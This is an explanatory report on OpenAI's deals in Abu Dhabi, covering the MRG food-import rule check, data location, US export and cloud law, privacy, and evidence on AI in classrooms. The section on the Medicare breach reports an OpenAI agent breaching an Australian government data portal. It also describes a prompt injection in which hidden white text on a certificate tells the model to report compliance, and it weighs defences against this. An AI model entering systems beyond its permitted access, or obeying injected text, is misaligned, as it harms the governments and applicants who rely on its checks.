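### A smaller choice of models

Keeping the processing in the UAE also limits which models Abu Dhabi can use. OpenAI's ChatGPT page lists only GPT-5.2 for processing there, including through the API, but the API documentation also lists GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Neither lists a model from the newer GPT-6 family.

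If MRG uses the standard service, it probably runs on one of those three models. They may be good enough for reading certificates, but they are a poor match for the "frontier" AI promised in the agreements signed the same day. OpenAI may have made a private arrangement for Abu Dhabi, or the signatories may be using "frontier" loosely.

### Which data centres does MRG use?

The announcement doesn't name the data centres. Stargate UAE, OpenAI's data-centre project with G42, is an obvious candidate, but MRG almost certainly did not run there when it launched. In May 2025, OpenAI promised a gigawatt of capacity, with the first 200 megawatts to go live in 2026. Digital Watch's *Stargate UAE marks a bold $30bn leap in AI infrastructure* gave the date for this first phase as the third quarter of 2026.

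Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported on 8 December that the first phase was complete, referring to construction. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, builders have finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and the site is entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and equipment. By 8 December, the food import pilot had been in production for at least five weeks, and OpenAI had about three weeks left to meet its 2026 target.

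MRG could move to Stargate UAE later. Oracle is a partner in that project, and its chairman, Larry Ellison, expects the full gigawatt to be enough to connect every UAE government agency to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

Abu Dhabi's government also has its own cloud. On 18 March 2025 the Department of Government Enablement (2025) announced a multi-year agreement with Microsoft and Core42, a G42 company, to build a "sovereign cloud", meaning one designed to keep data under the government's control. It runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Core42 adds its own control software, Insight. The department expected it to process more than 11 million digital interactions a day. TAMM handles about 17 million transactions a year, so "interactions" must include much smaller events, perhaps each page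 view.

Neither Gulf News nor CairoScene reports that MRG runs on the Microsoft and Core42 cloud. The model works through OpenAI's service, but ADAFSA's records and the converted rules could well be stored on that cloud. An application might then pass through two American companies' technology before an official sees the result.

Local data centres also carry a physical risk, and a service that must keep its computing in the UAE can't simply switch to a data centre in Europe when the local ones fail. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, The Straits Times reported. In April, Iran's armed forces warned that Stargate UAE was a potential target. Emirati officials have since considered spreading the project's later phases across the country, putting some facilities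 underground and adding air defences, though G42 said that work was progressing as planned.

### Why American law still matters

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities use a warrant or other legal order to demand data in an American technology company's "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is stored abroad. If MRG uses Zero Data Retention, OpenAI should have very little to hand over, so this setting may protect importers more than the location of the GPUs does.

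Microsoft is subject to the same law. In June 2025, Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval. Core42's controls may reduce this risk in Abu Dhabi, particularly if Microsoft can't read the data without a key that the government holds. The department did not say in its announcement who holds the keys.

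The American government also influences whether the service can run. It used its power over exports to approve Stargate UAE, according to Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025). In return for American chips and other technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by the American legal publication Lawfare, describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

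A similar order against OpenAI might not affect MRG, because the models available in the UAE are not OpenAI's newest. Relations between the US and the UAE are also good at the moment. The Next Web cites a Wall Street Journal report that Washington is giving the UAE more access to AI chips as a reward for its help in the war with Iran. But the MRG programme is meant to last, and American policy could change.

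### Could Abu Dhabi manage without OpenAI?

Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, or 13 working days. The invented office, which has ten officials and receives 150 applications a day, could cope with an interruption of that length if it still had all ten. They could check 140 applications a day by hand, leaving 130 extra cases at the end. If a manager had moved four of them to other work because the AI saved so much time, the remaining six could check only 84 a day, leaving 858 extra cases, and some of the food would spoil.

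OpenAI's model would be easier to replace if MRG has the mixed design that seems most sensible. The converted rules would be ordinary code that runs without OpenAI, and another model could read the certificates and labels. ADAFSA would first have to test the new model on past consignments, because it might make different reading errors. If the system instead relies on OpenAI's model to interpret the regulations in every case, ADAFSA would also have to test the new model's legal reasoning.

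The UAE has developed its own language models, including Jais and K2 Think, which Digital Watch counts among the country's growing capabilities. Anyone can download these two and run them on their own computers, so no foreign company could switch them off. ADAFSA could use the same test to find out whether they would work as well for this job as OpenAI's models. A Chinese model would be an awkward substitute because of what the UAE promised Washington about China.

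Another possibility is the adapted ChatGPT that OpenAI and G42 are building for the UAE. This would give the country more influence over the model's answers, but presumably no right to keep running the model if OpenAI withdrew it.

OpenAI can also end a service without a government order, as it did when it shut down its API for generating videos on 24 September 2026. It offers dated versions of its models, such as one of GPT-5.5 from April 2026, so ADAFSA could keep using a version it has tested, but only until OpenAI retires it. The contract may guarantee a notice period, which would matter a good deal because ADAFSA would have to repeat its tests.

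Abu Dhabi has a second large AI supplier, Microsoft. In July the Department of Government Enablement announced that it had given Microsoft's Copilot assistant to another 26,000 civil servants, for a total of 35,000. But Copilot would be a weak backup for MRG, because it is a tool for office work and has long depended on OpenAI's models.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The breach gives governments good reason to ask how OpenAI controls its systems and how quickly it will report a failure. The public accounts of MRG give no deadline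 for reporting failures.

The agent and MRG's rule check are very different kinds of software. An agent may use websites, programs and passwords to complete its task, so it could enter systems it should stay out of. A rule check only needs to receive documents and return an assessment. If ADAFSA has set it up that way, without internet access or permission to change records, it has no way to break into other systems.

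A dishonest exporter could still trick the model by adding tiny white text to a certificate, with instructions to report that the shipment meets every rule. A person would not see the text, but the model might follow it. Keeping the rules in ordinary code would help, because the model would only extract facts and could not approve anything. It could still extract a false date, so the official should compare the result with the original document.

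The difference may also shrink, because Abu Dhabi plans to use agents too. An agent that could request missing documents, update an application and contact another department would save officials more time than a rule check. But it would need access to more systems, and a mistake or an attack could do more damage.

### Privacy and surveillance

The UAE's federal data protection law of 2021 gives people rights over their personal data, including the right to see it and have it corrected. But the law excludes government data and public authorities that control or process personal data, so an applicant cannot use it against ADAFSA. It is also unlikely to help against OpenAI or Inception42 when they process government data.

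Little of the data is sensitive for now. A food import application may contain a manager's name and telephone number, but it mostly concerns goods. More of the data would be sensitive if MRG expanded into freelance licences, staff rules and access to government data. For example, an official checking an employee's leave might need medical certificates.

Abu Dhabi already shares medical data through its health information exchange, Malaffi, which held 3.5 billion clinical records from more than 3,000 facilities by August 2025, according to Rashid. The rules allow this sharing without a patient's written consent. Patients can ask the provider that collected their records to limit sharing, but Rashid found it unclear whether they can refuse AI analysis and still let doctors use the records for treatment.

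Critics worry about what the government could learn by combining so many services. The Next Web calls TAMM "a convenience and a surveillance system at once", because the state that renews a resident's identity card also sees their parking fines. MRG could add the reasons for a refused licence or permit to what the government already knows. Keeping the data in the UAE does not address this concern, because that is where the Emirati authorities can most easily reach it.

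In 2019 The New York Times reported that American officials believed ToTok, a messaging app popular in the UAE, was a spying tool for the Emirati government. The Associated Press identified G42, now the parent company of OpenAI's partner Inception42, as the app's only registered shareholder. One of ToTok's creators denied that it spied on users. The episode is a reason to want outside checks on who can see MRG's data, though it is not evidence that anyone misuses that data.

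Officials reply by citing their record, which Ruba Al Hassan says includes handling emergencies such as the pandemic. DGE's internal rules for each use of AI can also protect people, but applicants haven't seen those rules, so they can't enforce them.

The high level of trust in government reported in Edelman's 2026 Trust Barometer, which Rashid cites, supports the officials' argument. But the question was about government in general, and people can trust a government without wanting it to combine their records. Some may also hesitate to criticise it to a pollster. In 2018 a UAE court sentenced the human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor to ten years in prison over posts on social media.

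## What is planned for schools and universities?

OpenAI and Inception42 have agreed to support AI in education across the UAE for five years, but they do not appear to have announced a project at any school or university. Most of the more detailed plans come from the federal government, and nearly all of them predate the agreement.

### What the agreement covers

The announcement in Gulf News mentions education in two sentences, both of which also cover government and business. In the second, OpenAI and Inception42 commit to "jointly support AI adoption" in all three areas. The companies did not name any institutions or products, or give the learners' ages, the number of people they hope to reach, a start date or a cost. Neither company seems to have added these details since.

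"Support" could mean, for example, that the companies sell ChatGPT to a university, train teachers, or build software that helps a ministry plan timetables. In the last case, pupils might never use an OpenAI product.

The two companies also plan products for large organisations. Such organisations could include a big university or a company that owns dozens of schools, but probably not a single private school.

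### Who runs the existing plans?

Abu Dhabi's own government runs only one of the plans in this table.

| Plan | Who runs it | Whom it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education for Countries | OpenAI, with the UAE as a member | Not specified for the UAE | UAE joined in January 2026 |
| AI as a school subject | Federal Ministry of Education | Government schools | Taught since the 2025–26 school year |
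| AI training for 22,000 teachers and educators | Federal government | Types of school not specified | Announced in September 2026 |
| AI teaching initiative | Abu Dhabi's Department of Education and Knowledge | More than 170 private schools | Running |
| Rules and recommended tools | Federal Ministry of Education | Schools and parents | Published in stages during 2026 |
| Five-year agreement | OpenAI and Inception42 | "Education in the UAE" | Signed, with no project announced |

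### Education for Countries

OpenAI launched Education for Countries on 21 January 2026 to bring its tools into national education systems. The UAE was one of the first eight members. According to OpenAI (2026), the programme includes ChatGPT Edu, a version of ChatGPT for schools and universities, with a "study mode" that guides students through a problem instead of just giving the answer. Teachers and students can also take training courses and earn certificates in using AI. Members take part in research on whether the tools help people learn, and share their experience with each other.

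Membership does not necessarily mean that all of a country's schools will use ChatGPT. Italy's member, for example, is its conference of university rectors. OpenAI did not name the Emirati body that joined or say whether it was interested in schools, universities or both.

OpenAI usually starts with teachers, so they can lead the use of AI in their classrooms. High-school pupils then get access through small pilots that OpenAI develops with local leaders. University students can already use ChatGPT Edu, though OpenAI did not name any UAE universities that offer it.

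Four months later, OpenAI (2026) reported progress in five of the eight members, but not in the UAE. In Kazakhstan, more than 84,000 educators had completed training to prepare them for AI. The example from Greece was about start-up companies rather than classrooms. The update was a selection of highlights, so the UAE may have done work that OpenAI left out. It gave no figure for how many Emirati teachers or students were using ChatGPT Edu.

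The November announcement does not mention Education for Countries, and neither of OpenAI's two statements about the programme mentions Inception42. The five-year agreement may be a way to carry out the programme in the UAE, or a separate business arrangement.

### The AI curriculum

Teaching children about AI is different from using AI to teach them, and a school can do either without the other. The UAE's curriculum mostly does the first. According to Al Bayan, it has seven strands:

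- the basics of AI
- data, algorithms and machine learning
- using AI tools
- ethics and fairness
- uses of AI in society and in different industries
- innovation and project design
- policy and responsibility

Only the third is directly about using tools such as ChatGPT, and a teacher could cover much of the rest with a whiteboard.

AI became a formal subject in every grade of public schools in 2025–26, according to the UAE Ministry of Education. For 2026–27 the ministry merged it with technology courses, Rasheed reported in *UAE approves school curriculum changes for 2026-27*. The merger could make AI lessons more practical or reduce the time set aside for AI, depending on how schools divide the lessons.

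*Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (Paul, 2026) reported on 2 September 2026 that the federal cabinet had approved the plans. Government schools had already been teaching AI for a year, so "all schools" in the title suggests an extension to private ones. But in a post on X about the meeting, Sheikh Mohammed, the UAE's prime minister and ruler of Dubai, did not mention private schools. He wrote about training teachers and a new arrangement for offering the curriculum to education ministries in other countries.

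Abu Dhabi's Department of Education and Knowledge already runs its own AI teaching initiative in private schools, from kindergarten to Grade 12, according to الإمارات اليوم's *التعليم والمعرفة" تعزز تعليم الذكاء الاصطناعي في 170 مدرسة خاصة* (2026). The youngest children learn logical and critical thinking through play, away from screens. Older pupils use AI tools, judge the results and apply them to problems. By Grade 12, they are expected to be able to design AI systems that work on a large scale.

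The federal government also wants to teach AI without adding to screen time. Tes' *Why the UAE is rolling out an AI literacy curriculum* (2026) describes a reduction in screen use alongside the curriculum. *More AI and less screen time* (Abigael and Grassi, 2026) reports that teachers are using play and discussion to avoid relying more on devices. For example, a class of seven-year-olds could sort pictures of cats and dogs by hand, then discuss what would happen if somebody had labelled half of the cats as dogs. This would teach them about machine learning without any OpenAI product.

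### Training for 22,000 teachers

The planned training covers how to use AI as an assistant in teaching, assessment, curriculum analysis and lesson planning, and how to encourage pupils to innovate. Sheikh Mohammed did not give a deadline in the post or name a company to provide the courses. OpenAI offers teacher training through Education for Countries, so it could be involved, but the government has not linked its planned training to OpenAI's.

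More than 24,000 educators and support staff attended a ministry training week from 24 to 28 August, just before the school year began, according to Saseendran in *UAE Ministry of Education trains over 24,000 educators, school support staff*. The week also covered leadership and inclusive teaching. Many of them will presumably take the new courses, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

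### Which AI tools can pupils use?

The ministry has published its rules in several documents. The first was a manual on using AI safely in classrooms, which Education Middle East reported on 14 February in *UAE issues new AI guidelines for schools, use for under-13 students* (2026). In an annex, the ministry approved four chatbots for controlled use: ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Ata reported in *Which AI tools can students use in UAE schools?* that teachers must review the chatbots' output and that the ministry will update its guidance regularly.

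In late November the ministry and the office of the UAE's AI minister published a guide for parents that lists 12 tools. According to Ata's *From ChatGPT to Canva*, they are the four chatbots; Falcon, a language model developed in the UAE; Manus AI, an assistant; Perplexity and NotebookLM, for research; Canva and ImagineArt, for visual material; Suno, for music; and Lovable, for building apps.

Government schools may not be allowed to use all 12 tools in lessons. For 2026–27, the ministry has barred them from using digital learning tools that are not on its approved list, even free ones, according to tbreak, a technology website. The parents' guide recommends all 12, but the annex formally approved only four. The ministry may have approved the other eight since then. If it hasn't, a music teacher who asks a class to write a song with Suno could be breaking the rule, even though the guide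 recommends Suno.

ChatGPT is on both lists, so the uncertainty does not affect OpenAI. But the reports do not specify whether the ministry approved the ordinary version of ChatGPT, the education version or both.

Approval also comes with conditions. If a 14-year-old in a government school uses ChatGPT for a geography essay, the manual requires a teacher to supervise the work and give clear instructions. The pupil must check the facts, must not present ChatGPT's writing as their own, and can't use it in an exam. GDN Online reports that pupils may submit "approved" AI-generated text in coursework if they can show that they thoroughly understand it. The parents' guide is stricter about homework. According to Al Bayan, it tells pupils not to copy AI answers directly and encourages parents to teach them how to acknowledge the help.

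Private schools may have more freedom, since the ban on unapproved tools, as tbreak describes it, applies only to government schools. Khaleej Times' *ChatGPT, Gemini in UAE classrooms* (2026) reported in February that many private schools let pupils use AI for homework if they verify and cite the information. Private schools' approved tools included Leonardo AI and Gizmo AI, which are on neither of the ministry's lists.

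### Age limits

The manual bans generative AI for pupils who are under 13 or below a certain school year. Ata, in *UAE sets strict new rules on generative AI in schools*, gives that year as Year 7, while GDN Online gives it as Grade 7. In English-style schools, Year 7 is for children aged 11 and 12 and corresponds to Grade 6. The ministry more likely meant Grade 7, since its own schools use grades.

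The difference has little effect because the age limit of 13 also applies. Pupils usually start Grade 7 at about 12, so for part of the year only some of a class would be allowed to use ChatGPT. A teacher could wait until everyone is 13, or operate the chatbot at the front of the room. Whether the second option complies would depend on what the ministry means by "use".

The parents' guide also gives 13 as the minimum age for generative AI, but only as a recommendation. For other kinds of AI tools, it refers parents to the developers' age limits and advises them to supervise where necessary. OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT have required users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission if they are under 18.

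One of the guide's examples involving younger children is to use Gemini, ChatGPT or Copilot to create a story about recycling for Grade 3, whose pupils are about eight. This is consistent with the ban if a teacher or parent writes the instructions and the children only read the story.

Under the ban, students can use ChatGPT directly in Grades 7 to 12 at most, which is about half of their time at school. If the ministry keeps the ban, OpenAI and Inception42 will have to design any products for younger classes for teachers to use.

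### Pupils' data

The manual prohibits entering personal data about pupils, teachers or parents into AI systems, including names, photographs, audio and video recordings, identity details and contact information. According to Ata in *Does your child use AI?*, the parents' guide warns against sharing seven kinds of information, including locations, private family matters and passwords for school systems. Parents should tell the school immediately about cyberbullying, hacking or misuse of data.

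These rules are sensible but hard to follow. The guide suggests asking a chatbot to review geography essays, but an essay about a pupil's own neighbourhood may reveal where they live. A 13-year-old may also forget to delete their name from the top. Teachers can remind pupils, but in a class of 25 they can't read every message before a pupil sends it.

Taken literally, the ban on audio recordings would also prevent pupils from practising spoken English with ChatGPT, because the software has to receive audio of their voices. The ministry could make an exception for approved tools. A school that wants AI to record or transcribe a lesson needs explicit consent from everyone involved, so one family could stop it by refusing.

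OpenAI may use conversations on ordinary personal ChatGPT accounts to train its models unless the user opts out. When it launched ChatGPT Edu in 2024, it promised not to train on conversations in that version. Institutions manage the Edu accounts, which would fit the ministry's ban on creating outside accounts for pupils without permission. But a managed account normally includes a pupil's name or school email address, so the school would still need the ministry to allow the use of that personal data.

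The location of the data is also unclear. The November announcement says the AI for MRG and for the oil company ADNOC will run on computers in the UAE, but it does not say this about the AI for education.

Students' legal rights over their ChatGPT conversations may also depend on the type of school they attend. The federal data protection law excludes public authorities, which presumably include government schools, but private schools would normally have to comply with it.

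### Where could Inception42 come in?

Neither the companies nor the government has explained how the five-year agreement fits with the existing plans, so the last column of this table is inferred from who controls each type of institution.

| Institution | Who decides | What Inception42 could do |
|---|---|---|
| Government schools, including those in Abu Dhabi | Federal Ministry of Education | Adapt OpenAI's tools and submit them for approval |
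| Private schools in Abu Dhabi | Owners, supervised by the Department of Education and Knowledge | Sell to companies that own many schools |
| Universities | Usually each university, within federal licensing and accreditation rules | Install ChatGPT Edu and train staff |

Universities look like the easiest place to start. Their students are mostly adults, so the school age limit is irrelevant, and the ministry's list of school tools should not apply to them. Many are large enough to need help connecting ChatGPT to their own systems, which is the kind of work Inception42 sells. A university could also buy directly from OpenAI, unless the agreement gives Inception42 exclusive rights.

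Government schools would take longer to win but offer far more users, because the ministry's approval covers the whole country. According to tbreak, two of the ministry's departments examine each new tool. They check that it matches the national curriculum, protects children and their data, works in Arabic and English, and is accessible to pupils with disabilities. They also check whether the supplier offers training and ongoing technical support. ChatGPT has already been through some form of approval, but a new product based on it would presumably need its own. A local company with consultants could help OpenAI with the training and support, and the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI and G42 are adapting for the UAE might meet the language requirement.

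Neither the signing nor Abu Dhabi's support for it requires any of these institutions to choose OpenAI. The federal ministry is not a party to the agreement and has already approved chatbots from Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. A school that is satisfied with one of those would need a reason to switch, such as a lower price or a better Arabic version.

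## Does AI in the classroom help students learn?

AI has helped students learn in some trials, and in others it has made no difference or left them worse off. Students generally learn more when AI explains a subject or gives them practice than when it does their work, but neither use helps every time. Nobody appears to have published a trial of ChatGPT in UAE schools, so the only evidence for judging a rollout there comes from elsewhere.

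### How strong is the research?

Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University searched 1,686 papers on AI in education for strong evidence of cause and effect. They report in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) that only 52 met their standard. Of those, 42 tested tools for students, many of them at universities rather than schools. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* for Education Week that some uses looked more promising than others, but almost all came with caveats.

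Two of the university trials suggest that how students use AI matters. Brazilian students who prepared a presentation with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on it, compared with 5.8 for their classmates, but did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. American students who used AI to study an unfamiliar technical topic knew more than those who used traditional resources, immediately afterward and a week later. The gains lasted better among students who mainly asked the AI for explanations than among those who mainly had it draft their essays. But the students chose how to use the AI, so this difference may exist because more motivated students asked for more explanations.

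The economist David Deming is more optimistic. In *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026), he counted 49 broadly positive results among 75 studies, with 16 mixed or null and 10 negative. To check whether researchers were hiding bad results, he looked at the 14 studies that had definitely published their plans in advance. Nine of them were positive, almost the same proportion. That is reassuring, but 14 studies are too few to rule out a moderate bias.

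Summaries of the research can also mislead. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of meta-analyses, which are studies that combine the results of many others. All 39 found that AI helps, but the auditors found serious flaws in them.

### Three trials in schools

The three trials in this table tested what teenagers could do after using AI. A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.25 SD would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

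| Country and subject | Students | AI model | Result on the later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, maths | Nearly 1,000 in grades 9–11 | GPT-4 | 17% lower with a plain chatbot, about the same with a tutoring version |
| Nigeria, English | 759 tested, typically aged 15 | GPT-4, through Microsoft's Copilot | 0.24 SD higher |
| Sierra Leone, maths | 1,763 enrolled in grades 7–8, aged 13 or over | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro | 0.26 SD higher |

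#### Turkey: better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which a scientific journal published in 2025, describes an experiment at a large high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher explained a topic, the students practised it, and then they took an exam without laptops, books or notes.

During practice, one group of students used only textbooks and notes, and another used a program much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest used a tutoring version that had the correct solutions in advance and gave hints instead of answers.

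During practice, the plain chatbot group scored 48 percent higher than the textbook group, and the tutoring group scored 127 percent higher. On the exam, the plain chatbot group scored 17 percent lower than the textbook group. If the textbook group had averaged 60 marks, the plain chatbot group would have averaged about 50. The tutoring group did about as well as the textbook group, so the tutor largely avoided the harm but produced no measurable gain on the exam.

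*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) reports that most students with the plain chatbot simply asked for the answer. The chatbot was right only 51 percent of the time. Today's models would make far fewer mistakes in school maths, but copying a correct answer may not teach a student much either.

The students also misjudged their own progress. Those who used the plain chatbot thought they had learned as much as the others, and those who used the tutor thought they had done better. A UAE school that relied on homework marks and satisfaction surveys could therefore conclude that ChatGPT was helping students learn while their exam results fell.

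The experiment covered only about 15 percent of a semester's maths at one school. It also can't show whether the hints or the supplied solutions protected the tutoring group, because the researchers changed both at once.

#### Nigeria: an after-school programme

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a World Bank programme at nine public schools in Benin City. The researchers chose participants by lottery from students who had volunteered. Over six weeks in June and July 2024, the winners could attend twelve 90-minute sessions, where they worked in pairs with Copilot. Teachers supplied the opening instructions and kept the conversations on topic, but did not teach the lesson.

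The winners did better than the other volunteers on a paper test of English. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the school's own English exam, which covered more than the sessions had. That result is particularly encouraging because the programme's designers did not write the exam.

But the other volunteers had no after-school sessions. The winners could get up to 18 extra hours of English, so some of the gain may have come from additional study rather than from AI. Only 64 percent of the winners and 50 percent of the others took the final test, though the researchers still found a positive effect after allowing for this. The gain on the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, was 0.31 SD, but it fell to 0.16 SD without the largest school.

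The paper estimates that a full school year could bring gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations. The top figure would put an average student ahead of nearly 99 percent of their peers. That is hard to believe, and the estimate assumes that students would keep improving at the same rate for six times as long.

#### Sierra Leone: AI in ordinary lessons

The trial in Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) avoided the problem of extra study time. It ran in 48 maths classes at 12 schools between October and December 2025. The researchers randomly chose half the classes to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks, while the other classes had normal lessons. Teachers in both groups received the same training.

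Teachers set the goals, students worked in pairs with Gemini, and the class then discussed what it had learned. Students mainly sought direct answers in only 5 percent of conversations, whereas students using the plain chatbot in Turkey mostly sought direct answers. The gain of 0.26 standard deviations reflects this whole way of teaching, so the trial can't show how much of it came from Gemini.

Google makes Gemini and ran the trial, but it hired an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and administer the tests. The estimate's 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, so the true effect could be tiny or very large.

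In both African trials, students who were already doing well gained the most. A rollout in the UAE could raise the average and still leave weaker students further behind.

### What have other trials found?

Walker and colleagues describe a larger, less encouraging trial in the United States. Researchers added an AI tutor to maths software for 6,997 students in grades 6 to 8. The students worked more slowly, answered fewer questions and did no better overall on a later test. Schools in the UAE may be more like American schools than like schools in Sierra Leone, where an AI tutor may help more because qualified teachers are scarce.

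In an experiment with GPT-5, 199 American college students learned more when the chatbot immediately gave them the answer and an explanation than when it began with encouragement and hints. Among 241 German students in grades 7 to 9, adding study advice to a GPT-4o chatbot made no significant difference to what they learned. Whether a "study mode" helps could therefore depend on what it tells students and how old they are. *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning* (Langreo, 2026) also reports that AI's effects on learning can vary with a child's age and the skill involved.

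Giving AI to teachers can also affect students. In a one-semester trial with 193 teachers in Turkey, those given a GPT-4o assistant used it mainly to produce teaching materials, which they edited little. Their students became less motivated and less confident, even though nobody had told them about the AI. Average exam scores did not change, but scores fell among students of lower-performing teachers. In England, science teachers given ChatGPT and a guide to using it saved 25 minutes a week on lesson preparation, and the researchers detected no loss of quality. The UAE's planned training could help if it shows teachers how to check and adapt what AI produces.

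### Estonia, the closest comparison

Estonia has gone further than most countries with ChatGPT Edu. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced plans to provide it to secondary schools nationwide, starting with grades 10 and 11 by September 2025. OpenAI reported that the software had reached more than 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers by May 2026. The national programme, AI Leap, was to reach vocational schools next, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026).

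AI Leap also developed its own learning app for students. *Un ChatGPT que fa preguntes, l'estratègia d'Estònia per integrar la IA* (Fàbregas Gomis, 2026) describes a version of ChatGPT that asks questions. Upper secondary schools were the first to try it.

OpenAI is studying the effects on learning with AI Leap, the University of Tartu and Stanford, and has promised to publish the findings. No learning results had appeared by November, when OpenAI published a report on its work with schools in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. A Korean summary of it, *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), gives these figures from Estonia's first year:

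- Of 828 teachers who answered a survey, 794 had used AI for work.
- The 723 teachers who estimated their time savings put them at 1.8 hours a week on average.
- The student app scored 3.07 out of 5 for satisfaction among 182 respondents, and far more of them would discourage others from using it than would recommend it.

The teachers' estimate is lower than one from Slovakia, where OpenAI reported savings of about five hours a week from an early survey. Both estimates rely on people guessing how long their work would have taken without AI, and enthusiastic users may be more likely to answer.

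Access to the software did not guarantee that schools could use it. For Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026), a participant in AI Leap's student programme interviewed 22 students and 11 teachers at five schools. The schools differed widely, and people at some of them did not know how to create an account.

Emanuele Bardone, a researcher at the University of Tartu, argues in the podcast episode *Is Estonia leading the world with school AI?* that Estonia's programme may also be hard to copy. The UAE has many private schools with different curricula, so a single national programme would probably be harder to run there. The UAE could more easily borrow Estonia's approach to risk. AI Leap has published an independent assessment by the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, which covers teaching practices, data use and technology partners as well as the app.

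### Do the PISA results show that AI harms learning?

On PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, students who reported using AI chatbots for schoolwork scored about 20 points lower in science, on average, than those who did not. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education, said this does not show that the chatbots caused the difference.

Suppose that chatbots have no effect on learning, and that 100 weaker students average 450 points while 100 stronger ones average 550. Weaker students find homework harder, so 60 of them use a chatbot, compared with 40 of the stronger ones.

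| | Weaker students (450 points) | Stronger students (550 points) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a chatbot | 60 | 40 | 490 |
| Do not use one | 40 | 60 | 510 |

The users score 20 points lower even though the chatbot did them no harm. Chatbots could also be helping weaker students without fully closing the real gap, or they could be doing harm. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as family income, but not for everything that leads a student to use AI.

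*Friend or foe?* (2026), published by the European Commission's Directorate-General for Education, Youth, Sport and Culture, cites experiments in which students learned more by engaging with AI than by copying from it. It goes too far in stating that PISA 2025 "confirmed" this. The survey may fit that explanation, but students who were already stronger may also be more likely to use AI thoughtfully.

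Experiments are better evidence for the OECD's concerns. According to *AI is in nearly every classroom*, the OECD's 2026 Digital Education Outlook found that students often produce better work with AI but lose the advantage, or even do worse, once the AI is taken away.

### Should schools restrict AI or teach students to use it?

In September 2026, New York City, the largest American school district, banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles, the second largest, announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026).

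Parents had been campaigning for limits on AI in classrooms. In *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*, Keierleber describes Kelly Clancy, a New York mother who joined other parents in demanding a moratorium after her fourth-grade son said that AI reading assessments were replacing physical books. Their caution is reasonable because schools usually can't undo a year of poor teaching, and researchers have not yet shown that AI brings lasting gains.

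OpenAI argues for more guidance and better-trained teachers. In *Closing the AI guidance gap in education*, published eight days after the Abu Dhabi signing, the company wrote that more capable AI makes teachers more important. The accompanying report cites a survey of 5,000 students aged 13 to 19 in ten European countries, in which 79 percent had used AI for schoolwork but only 47 percent had received guidance. OpenAI has a commercial interest in schools choosing guidance over bans, but the gap is still a problem if the figures are right.

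Deming, who does not sell AI to schools, also opposes bans that teachers can't enforce. In a Brown University course that banned AI, students averaged 96 percent on a take-home exam but 49 percent on a supervised final exam. The two exams may have differed in difficulty, but such a large drop suggests that many students ignored the ban.

A classroom ban does little to stop students using AI for homework. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper discussed in FutureEd's *From the Field*, compared maths problems that students could easily paste into a chatbot with graph problems that they couldn't. After ChatGPT appeared, older students spent less time on the easily pasted problems when working without supervision. When they were supervised, their odds of answering such problems correctly fell by about 25 percent relative to the graph problems. A student who would have got 80 percent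 right would instead get about 75 percent.

This evidence supports both sides' worries. It suggests that unsupervised AI use is harming learning, and that the harm happens outside school, where a school ban doesn't apply. Lessons in using AI well might help, but a student at home who gets tired of one chatbot's hints can ask another for the answer.

The UAE's policy is close to New York's for younger students. The UAE supports AI lessons and trained teachers, but it bans generative AI for students under 13, and New York's ban ends when students leave middle school at about 14. The main disagreement is about older teenagers, for whom the UAE's policy differs much more from Los Angeles's than from New York's.

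### How could Abu Dhabi find out whether it works?

OpenAI describes its school projects as research partnerships, but in its May update it gave details of a learning study only for Estonia. Abu Dhabi could run its own study. The most important measure would be how well students perform without AI in a supervised exam several weeks after the lessons. The number of active accounts and the quality of homework would not measure what students can do without AI.

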